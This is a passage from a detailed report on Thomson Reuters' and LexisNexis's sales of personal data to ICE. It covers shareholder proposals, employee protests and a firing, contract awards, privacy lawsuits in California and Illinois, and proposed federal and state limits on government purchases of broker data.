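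The board called a further study "duplicative". It said that CLEAR was not a surveillance tool, that the company audits customers and monitors for suspicious activity, and that it would investigate any use that was legal in the United States but ran counter to international human rights norms. LawNext noted that the board did not directly answer the point about combined tools. The union wanted to know how many audits the company carries out each year, how many have ended in a terminated contract, and how it keeps restricted credit header data out of immigration work.

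On June 10, 2026, 95.4 per cent of votes went against the proposal and 3.7 per cent in favour. The union's estimate of 15 per cent support among independent shareholders again fits a turnout of about 90 per cent. Events do not easily explain the fall from over 70 per cent, since ICE's conduct had become much more controversial. LawNext attributed the weak 2025 result to the company's adoption of the UN principles. The record of the 2021 vote supports this, because ISS backed the union that year partly on the grounds that the Trust Principles might be outdated and that the UN principles should inform the company's strategy. By 2026 the company had met that objection and completed two assessments. Investors who mainly wanted a recognised process had one, so the concession the union won in 2022 probably reduced its support in later votes.

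The timing of the second assessment weakened the board's case. The consultancy finished it before Operation Metro Surge, the immigration crackdown in Minneapolis and St Paul in the winter of 2025–2026, and the next is not due until 2028 because assessments run on a three-year cycle.

### Why lawyers find it hard to leave

Lawyers have leverage because they are the companies' customers. The 2019 open letter relied on this, and law students have since run their own campaigns, including End the Contract. LexisNexis's reassuring email to law school staff in 2019 suggests that it took the criticism seriously.

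Law firms can't easily boycott either company, because the two dominate legal research and both sell to ICE. In 2019 a firm could have moved from Westlaw to Lexis, whose parent company, RELX, then did far less business with ICE. The 2021 LexisNexis contract removed that option, and a firm that now cancels one service will probably end up paying for the other.

Giving up both services is harder still. Court opinions are available free, but lawyers also pay for tools that show whether a later court has overruled a decision, and a lawyer who misses such a ruling can lose a client's case. Students have less to lose, but they have no subscriptions to cancel because their schools pay for them. They can still shame the companies at recruitment and training events, and they are the companies' future customers. A law school that dropped a service would be sending graduates to employers who expect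 them to know it.

### The employees' protest

In 2026 some of the companies' lawyers and journalists took up the issue. After federal agents shot and killed Renée Good and Alex Pretti in Minneapolis in January, near a large Thomson Reuters office in Eagan, an employee of the company shared a post in an internal chat that called it a top corporate collaborator with ICE. Billie Little, a legal editor in Oregon who had worked at Thomson Reuters for about two decades, told NPR that management turned off comments on the post (*She raised concerns about her company's contracts with ICE*, 2026). She had thought CLEAR was for catching traffickers and people who exploit children.

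Little and ten others formed the Committee to Restore Trust, which wrote to management on February 20. The committee asked for an all-staff meeting on oversight of the ICE contracts, and said the products might be helping ICE violate the Constitution and sanctuary laws. It also said that many of the staff, who are licensed lawyers, feared a conflict between their jobs and their professional oaths.

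Counts of the committee's supporters vary. NPR counted about 170 signatures, while 404 Media's *Thomson Reuters Fired Worker For Speaking Out About ICE, Former Employee Says* put the number at more than 200. *Thomson Reuters Is Profiting Off of ICE'S Reign of Terror* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports that Little and four others signed on the committee's behalf, and that the committee grew out of a chat group of 180. By any of these counts, fewer than 1% of the company's 27,000 employees took part.

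Management thanked the group for its courage five days later, but Little said nothing else happened. In an internal post reported on March 3, vice president Kevin Appold told staff that the company prohibits customers from using CLEAR to find undocumented immigrants "who have not committed crimes". The company later removed the post. It had also taken down a web page saying that CLEAR was "not designed" for deporting such people.

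The restriction remains, but the version the company gave reporters that summer, quoted in Democracy Docket's *ICE backs off exclusive voter fraud contract with Thomson Reuters*, covers deportation "solely on the basis of the individual's immigration status". ICE could therefore avoid it by saying that it was also investigating fraud. Protesters in Minneapolis had described agents who knew their names and addresses, apparently from their number plates. The company's terms say that customers should not use its vehicle registration data for immigration enforcement, but ICE has other ways to look up a plate, so these accounts do not show that anyone broke those terms.

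The New York Times reported on the protest on March 11. Five days later, human resources staff told Little that she was under investigation for breaking confidentiality and data-sharing rules, and on March 20 the company fired her. She filed a lawsuit in federal court in Oregon on April 14, according to Bloomberg Law's *Thomson Reuters Ex-Worker Claims Retaliation Over ICE Letter* (2026). She sued under a state law that forbids employers from firing workers for reporting conduct the workers reasonably believe is illegal. She is asking for her job back, along with lost wages and damages.

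In its June 23 answer to the suit, Thomson Reuters said that among the employees who had voiced concerns, it had found only Little to have disclosed confidential information without permission and misused its electronic systems. If the others who signed the same letter kept their jobs, that would support the company's account. It would also be consistent with Little's, because she was the group's most prominent leader. The case may depend on what she disclosed and to whom, which the company has not said publicly. The company was still contesting the suit in August.

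Ginsburg reports a second departure, that of Evan Jacoby, a journalist on contract to Reuters who had joined the chat. He lost his position on April 17, and the Reuters Guild filed a charge with the National Labor Relations Board on his behalf. ABA Journal's *Journalists push back against parent companies' ICE contracts* reports that several Reuters journalists had also signed an internal letter asking the parent company what human rights checks it had made.

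In February 2026, with LexisNexis's ICE contract about to expire, unionized employees of Law360 and MLex, two RELX news services, also asked RELX's chief executive and board not to renew it. If RELX renewed it anyway, they wanted a live meeting with the decision-makers and a public review of the contract's effect on human rights. They reminded RELX of its claim that ICE would concentrate on serious criminals, and cited DHS documents showing that only 14 per cent of the 400,000 people ICE detained in 2025 had serious criminal records. In August 2026, ICE was still planning to buy from LexisNexis.

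The employees and the union helped each other. Thomson Reuters staff told the Times reporter about the union's work, and the union cited the protest as a business risk in its 2026 proposal. Paromita Shah, the executive director of Just Futures Law, told Ginsburg that "We just provide the tools" was a convenient excuse.

### Thomson Reuters' contracts since 2021

Thomson Reuters won more work from ICE despite this pressure. After ICE's CLEAR subscription ran out in February 2021, the company's main ICE contract was the $22.8 million licence plate deal it won that May. Phan Nay describes the deal as access to a "law enforcement investigative database", which is the name of the ICE programme, but Thomson Reuters supplied only the plate data. The deal expired at the end of May 2026. The plate data contract that NPR reported, dated May 2025 and worth nearly $5 million, is probably the deal's last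 year, since a fifth of $22.8 million is about $4.6 million.

DHS has also bought CLEAR itself. A $5.9 million contract ran out in March 2026, and the department signed a new one at the end of that month. Phan Nay values the new contract at $2.4 million and Ginsburg at $7.4 million; one figure may be for the first year and the other for the full term. HigherGov's *Notice of Award* (2025) records that ICE separately awarded $3.56 million for maritime intelligence and satellite data in September 2025 without inviting other bids. In April 2026, BCGEU estimated that the company's active DHS and ICE contracts could be worth about $60 million.

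The next award was twice as large as all of those combined. It continued work that the defence contractor CACI had done from September 2020 to March 2025, for which ICE committed about $106 million. Wilkinson obtained the CACI papers from Democracy Forward, a legal group that had got them through a records request. The papers required a "continuous monitoring and alert service" that could follow one million people, using sources that included the deep web, the part of the internet that search engines don't index.

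ICE began looking for a replacement in May 2025 and expected companies to compete. *TRSS Wins $125M ICE Data Analytics BPA* (Smith, 2026) reports that more than 50 responded and that ICE judged 17 of them capable of the general type of work. The agency then revised its requirements for proprietary capabilities and concluded that the only qualified company was Thomson Reuters Special Services (TRSS), the subsidiary that also holds the maritime contract.

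In July 2026 ICE announced that it would give TRSS the work without competition. 404 Media's *ICE to Pay Thomson Reuters $125 Million to Find 'Voter Fraud'* brought the notice to light. In it, ICE gave a new purpose for the data, which was to support a "presidential mandate" to identify voter fraud, immigration fraud and threats to national security. The employee committee, which by then had about 200 members, asked the company to do no further business with DHS or ICE until an independent board had audited how the agencies used its products in 2026. Thomson Reuters replied that it does not comment on specific contracts (Ginsburg, 2026, *Thomson Reuters Employees Demand That ICE "Leave Our Cities"*). In Canada, New Democratic Party leader Avi Lewis urged the prime minister to block the deal, according to The Week's *ICE is using a major data broker to mine for 'fraud'*.

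On August 12, ICE dropped the plan to skip competition and took down the document justifying it. Democracy Docket credited public outcry, but ICE cited "industry feedback", which suggests that rival contractors had objected. ICE has not published the feedback. Civil rights groups had asked Congress for hearings the day before, so the timing is consistent with either explanation.

About five weeks after the reversal, ICE still gave TRSS the contract, having received only one offer. It is unclear why none of the other companies bid, but they had little reason to if ICE kept the requirements that had ruled them out before. The agreement allows ICE to order up to $125 million of work over five years, or $25 million a year, close to what it had been paying CACI.

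The work is for HSI, ICE's investigative branch, and covers screening, vetting, developing leads and criminal analysis. The withdrawn justification called for continuous monitoring of up to one million "entities", which can include companies as well as people, with alerts when something about them changed. It cited CLEAR among the TRSS products that met ICE's needs. It also listed risk-scoring models, which ICE had not required in its 2020 solicitation for the LexisNexis contract. A DHS spokesperson told Wilkinson, who had asked what would prevent misuse of the new system, that the department would not comment on "law enforcement sensitive methods".

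## Lawsuits and legislation against the sale of personal data

People whose personal details were for sale sued Thomson Reuters in California in 2020 and LexisNexis Risk Solutions in Illinois in 2022. Both groups of plaintiffs said the company they were suing had compiled profiles of them without consent, sold access and kept the money. Both sued under a state law against unfair business practices and for unjust enrichment, the doctrine that makes someone give up a gain it would be unfair to keep. Thomson Reuters paid $27.5 million to settle, and a judge dismissed the LexisNexis case at the first stage.

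### The California settlement

Cat Brooks and Rasheed Shabazz filed *Brooks v. Thomson Reuters* on December 3, 2020, on behalf of Californians whose details the company sold through CLEAR. On August 16, 2021, Judge Edward Chen dismissed a claim that the company had exploited the plaintiffs' names and likenesses, but let the unfair-competition and unjust-enrichment claims proceed. At that stage a judge asks only whether the plaintiffs could win if their allegations were true, so the ruling did not establish that selling CLEAR was unlawful.

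Chen certified both claims as a class action in July 2023, and that November an appeals court refused to review his decision. Certification expanded the case from two people with small individual claims to nearly everyone in the state. By May 2024, the company had agreed to the outline of a settlement. In the *Class Action Settlement Agreement*, signed that August, it denied every allegation.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in its *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2025), put the class at about 40 million people. After lawyers' fees of $6,875,000 and other costs, roughly $19.4 million remained for class members. If everyone had claimed a share, each would have received about 48 cents. Fewer than 1 per cent did, according to Courthouse News' *Judge approves $27.5 million settlement against Thomson Reuters* (2025), which works out to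 at least $48 each. The low response is unsurprising because the lawyers advertised the settlement mainly through online ads, Facebook, Instagram and Google. The agreement did not require Thomson Reuters, which sells a product for finding people's current addresses, to help notify class members.

The company also agreed to change CLEAR for four years, starting within six months of the settlement becoming final. If nobody appealed, the changes should run until about September 2029. Californians do not have to show a driving licence when they ask the company to delete their data. The company must then delete what it stores and ask its suppliers to stop sending that person's details, but the suppliers apply their own deletion policies. Someone whose data has been deleted can still appear in a report on somebody else, and the exceptions in California's privacy statute still apply.

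The agreement also changes CLEAR's default settings. For new users, the standard report must leave out or limit relatives, associates and neighbours unless the customer chooses to include them. A search for a person shows no more than 500 results, and CLEAR deletes saved reports after seven days unless the customer keeps them. An ICE agent could reverse all three settings. The company must also "substantially increase" its yearly audits of customers, but the agreement sets no number and does not require it to publish the results, which BCGEU was still asking for in 2026. The audits check whether a use is legal, and federal law already lets government agencies use many of these records.

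None of the changes limits sales to ICE. Cohen Milstein, one of the two law firms for the class, says the suit sought to stop the company from profiting from people's information without their consent. The settlement does not end that business. Class members who did not opt out cannot sue again over the claims it covers, even if they collected no money.

Just Futures Law had no visible part in this result. The settlement and final order list only Gibbs Law Group and Cohen Milstein as class counsel, and neither Just Futures Law nor Mijente was a plaintiff. Just Futures Law may have helped earlier in the case, but the campaign's own suit was the one in Illinois.

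### The Illinois dismissal

Three activists sued LexisNexis in a Cook County, Illinois, court together with Mijente and Organized Communities Against Deportations, a Chicago group. Their lawyers included three from Just Futures Law, according to the counsel list in *Ramirez v. LexisNexis Risk Solutions* (2024). The case moved to federal court, where Judge LaShonda Hunt dismissed it on April 8, 2024.

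The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois rejected all four claims on their substance in its *Memorandum Opinion and Order*. Thakker's post attributes the dismissal to lack of standing, but Judge Hunt found standing lacking only for the right to sue under Illinois's consumer fraud statute. She thought the two organisations could probably represent their members, since they wanted a court order and not damages, but this made no difference once the claims had failed.

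The consumer fraud claim failed for several reasons. The statute protects people who buy something or whose complaint is sufficiently linked to consumers in general. The plaintiffs had bought nothing from LexisNexis, but they argued that a company with a file on almost every consumer affects the whole market. Hunt answered that LexisNexis directs its business at its 400,000 customers, such as companies and police forces, even if the sales affect the people in the files.

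Hunt also did not find the sales unfair. The plaintiffs said that LexisNexis was undermining the Illinois Trust Act, Cook County's ordinance on ICE detention requests and Chicago's Welcoming City ordinance. Hunt replied that none of these prohibits "the monetizing of consumer data". This is hard to dispute, because the three measures regulate public officials and do not mention brokers.

The plaintiffs also said that people had no real way to get out of the database. Hunt pointed to the opt-out described in their own complaint and compared it to a number on junk faxes that recipients could call to stop them. Her reasoning is weaker here because people who get a junk fax know who sent it, while most people in Accurint have never heard of it. The plaintiffs also alleged that LexisNexis had to consider opt-out requests but did not have to grant them.

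The statute also requires a financial loss, which excludes anxiety and loss of privacy. The plaintiffs said that their data was worth money and that LexisNexis should have paid for it, but Illinois courts do not count a defendant's gain as a plaintiff's loss.

The plaintiffs' other privacy claim was for intrusion upon seclusion, which covers acts such as wiretapping or looking through someone's windows. Hunt found no intrusion, because the plaintiffs had not alleged that LexisNexis obtained the data unlawfully. She also held that the data was not private. Illinois precedent limits private facts to matters such as health, sex lives and family problems, and excludes names, addresses, phone numbers and even Social Security numbers. Hunt considered each kind of information separately and did not address the campaign's main point about compiled profiles.

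Hunt dismissed the unjust enrichment claim along with the claims it depended on. She also dismissed the last claim, for a declaration of the plaintiffs' rights, because it added nothing to the others. She gave the plaintiffs until April 29, 2024 to file a new complaint. There is no public sign that they did so or appealed, so her ruling appears to have ended the case.

### Why the results differed

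Both federal judges applied state law and decided the same kind of motion, so the facts had little to do with the different outcomes. The California plaintiffs had more law to rely on. Voters there added a right to privacy to the state constitution in 1972, and the state's courts enforce it against companies as well as the government. The California Consumer Privacy Act also lets residents see and delete their data and object to its sale. Judge Chen relied on both, and on a passage from a 1989 Supreme Court opinion that describes privacy as including control over information about oneself.

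The Illinois plaintiffs cited his ruling, but Hunt was not bound by it and had no comparable state law to apply. The Illinois constitution also protects privacy, and courts have applied it to medical and financial information, but the plaintiffs could not name a case that extended it to addresses and phone numbers. The data statute they cited covers what a company must do after a breach. A suit like *Brooks* therefore has a much better chance in a state with privacy laws like California's, and many of the people ICE looks for live in states without such laws.

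Some legal scholars think unjust enrichment could fill that gap. Bernard Chao argues in *Privacy Losses as Wrongful Gains* (2021) that it suits privacy cases because it is based on what the company gained, while other claims often fail when people cannot show what they lost. That was one of the problems in Illinois, but unjust enrichment did not solve it because the state does not recognise the doctrine as a separate claim. The plaintiffs still had to show that LexisNexis had done something wrong, and Hunt had already decided that they had not shown this.

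She also cited a 1995 Illinois decision about American Express, which ranked cardholders by their spending and sold the information to merchants. The court held that one cardholder's details were worth little or nothing alone, and that the company created the value by combining them. This reasoning is awkward for the campaign, which also says that compiling the records makes them powerful. A court that agrees can conclude that most of the value belongs to the company that compiled them.

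The theory has some support in California, where the claim survived for more than three years, but no court decided whether Thomson Reuters had been unjustly enriched. Law360's *Final Judgment Entered For $27.5 Million Thomson Reuters Data-Selling Settlement* (2025) reports that the final judgment dismissed the claim along with the one for unfair competition. The law firm Barclay Damon, in *Transparency in Data Practices* (2025), warns businesses that the case shows the risk of selling personal data even when it comes from public sources. The warning is sensible given the cost of a lawsuit, but the settlement does not bind other courts.

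Even a complete win on this theory might not achieve what the campaign wants. People who fear deportation want to keep their addresses from ICE, and a share of the profits would not stop the sales. A very large award might make the business unprofitable, but Thomson Reuters paid about 69 cents per Californian for nearly eight years of sales to all its customers.

### Utility records and credit headers

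The clearest reduction in what the brokers sell came in 2021, when the utility-records exchange yielded to pressure from Senator Wyden without a lawsuit or a new law. CLEAR lost the exchange's data, but the effect on Accurint is unknown.

Investigators can still ask a particular company for a customer's details, and ICE can issue an administrative subpoena without a judge's approval, though the company may contest it. But ICE can no longer search millions of accounts at once, so it has to know which company to ask. The exchange made this change voluntarily, and no federal statute would stop it from reversing the decision.

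Credit headers are still for sale. When someone opens a credit card, Equifax and Experian pass the header data to Thomson Reuters, according to Raw Story's *Privacy nightmare unleashed as Trump's ICE finds 'unregulated' way to track people* (2026), a summary of reporting by 404 Media. ICE may therefore still be able to find the recent address of a person who moves and applies for a new card, although people who do not use credit generate less of this data.

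In December 2024, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that supervises credit bureaus, proposed a rule that would have treated credit headers, including those in CLEAR and Accurint, as part of a credit report. Companies may sell credit reports only for purposes listed in the Fair Credit Reporting Act. The bureau withdrew the proposal in May 2025, under the Trump administration, saying that such a rule was not necessary or appropriate at the time.

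Investigators and data companies objected to the rule, saying they use headers to find suspects and detect fraud. The rule might also have done less against ICE than its supporters hoped, because a separate section of the same act already lets credit bureaus give government agencies a person's name, current and former addresses, and employers. ICE could have lost easy access to birth dates and Social Security numbers but still gotten the address, which is usually what it needs to make an arrest.

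### The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act

The main proposal in Congress, the *Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act*, would have restricted government buyers instead of data brokers. It would have barred police and intelligence agencies from buying certain records about anyone in the United States, whatever their immigration status. The House of Representatives passed the bill on April 17, 2024. The Senate received it the next day but took no further recorded action, according to LegiScan's *Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act*, and the bill expired with that Congress.

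The 2024 bill was mainly about phones and online accounts. The Congressional Budget Office's analysis, *H.R. 4639, Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act* (2023), describes the bill as covering customer information, including names and addresses, from companies such as social media, email and mobile phone providers. The bill would still have applied after the information passed through several brokers. But most of the data in CLEAR and Accurint comes from other sources, and the bill expressly exempted licence plate reader data, which was Thomson Reuters's main product for ICE at the time.

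A broader version is part of the Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026. It would bar federal law enforcement agencies from buying almost any data linked to an identifiable person, with exceptions such as background checks done with written consent. It would also bar them from getting the data from another agency that had bought it. Based on their wording, the two bills would affect the brokers' records roughly as follows.

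| Type of record | 2024 bill | 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Customer details from phone companies | Covered | Covered |
| Location data from phones | Covered | Covered |
| Credit headers | Mostly not covered | Covered |
| Licence plate reader data | Exempt | Probably covered |
| Driver and vehicle records | Not covered | Unclear |
| Public court, property and jail records | Exempt | Exempt |

It is unclear whether the 2026 bill exempts driver records, because its wording differs slightly from the 2024 bill's. The 2024 bill exempted government records that are lawfully available "to the public". The 2026 bill exempts data lawfully available "through" government records and does not mention the public. Driver records are not public, but states may lawfully sell them to brokers, so ICE could argue that the exemption covers them. In the invented search for Mateo, either bill would stop ICE from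 buying the phone company's record of his old account, but the car registration with his new address might still be for sale.

Both bills would also keep illegally bought data out of official hearings, including those before government departments. This ban matters in deportation cases because immigration judges work for the Justice Department, and their courts mostly do not apply the constitutional rule against illegally obtained evidence.

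The Biden White House opposed the 2024 bill, arguing that private companies and foreign governments could still buy the same data, so Americans would gain no privacy while their own government lost a source of intelligence. This is a fair criticism of the data market, but it overlooks that the government, unlike an advertiser, can arrest and deport people. Agencies could still get the records through a court order or other legal process, though more slowly and only if they knew whose records they wanted. In a March briefing, the Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute that supports the bill, cited a government working group's warning that nobody in the intelligence community knew exactly what data it had bought. That weakens the case for letting agencies police their own purchases.

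### The fight over Section 702

The proposal's chances in 2026 have depended on Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant. Congress has to renew the law periodically, which gives privacy advocates an opportunity to attach other reforms. The watchdog group POGO counts two bills that would attach reforms to the renewal and also address data brokers: Wyden's Government Surveillance Reform Act and the SAFE Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Mike Lee.

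In April 2026, Representative Warren Davidson, who sponsored the 2024 bill, filed an amendment to add its text to a House bill (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The House later passed a renewal of Section 702 that critics said contained no meaningful reforms, by 235 votes to 191, Truthout reported. An attempt to extend the programme failed in the Senate in early June, when seven Republicans joined nearly every Democrat in voting against it, according to Common Dreams (2026). Section 702 lapsed later that month.

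Democrats won control of the next Congress in November, but some of their intelligence specialists, including Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, want to renew the programme before that Congress meets (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). Supporters hope to put the renewal into the annual defence bill (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). According to a letter published by the Congressional Hispanic Caucus, the House added an amendment to the 2023 defence bill, without opposition, that would have closed the data-broker loophole, but the final law left it out.

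Demand Progress argues in *Jim Himes Betrays Dems by Endorsing Trump's Surveillance Agenda* (2026) that reformers will have more leverage in the new Congress. That is probably true if Section 702 is still lapsed in January. If Congress renews it first, the data-broker proposal will have to be attached to another bill or pass on its own.

### What states and counties can do

States cannot forbid a federal agency to buy data, but they can regulate brokers and their own agencies. A 2025 Montana law, which does not apply to ICE, stops the state's own and local agencies from buying certain electronic data they would otherwise need a warrant to get.

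Since August 2026, California's Delete Act has required registered data brokers to act on deletion requests that residents make through a single state website. The industry objected that criminals could use the website to erase their traces and make fraud harder to detect. The act exempts public records and data covered by federal credit-reporting and financial privacy laws, which addresses much of this objection. The exemptions also cover much of the data in CLEAR and Accurint, including many credit headers.

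A state has the most control over records it creates. To avoid Oregon's problem with driver records, a state could refuse to sell them to brokers or forbid brokers to pass them on for immigration enforcement. A complete ban on sales would also affect insurers and employers, who use the brokers to check driving histories. A ban on resale to ICE would depend on the state's ability to audit the brokers. Counties can put similar conditions in their contracts with data firms.
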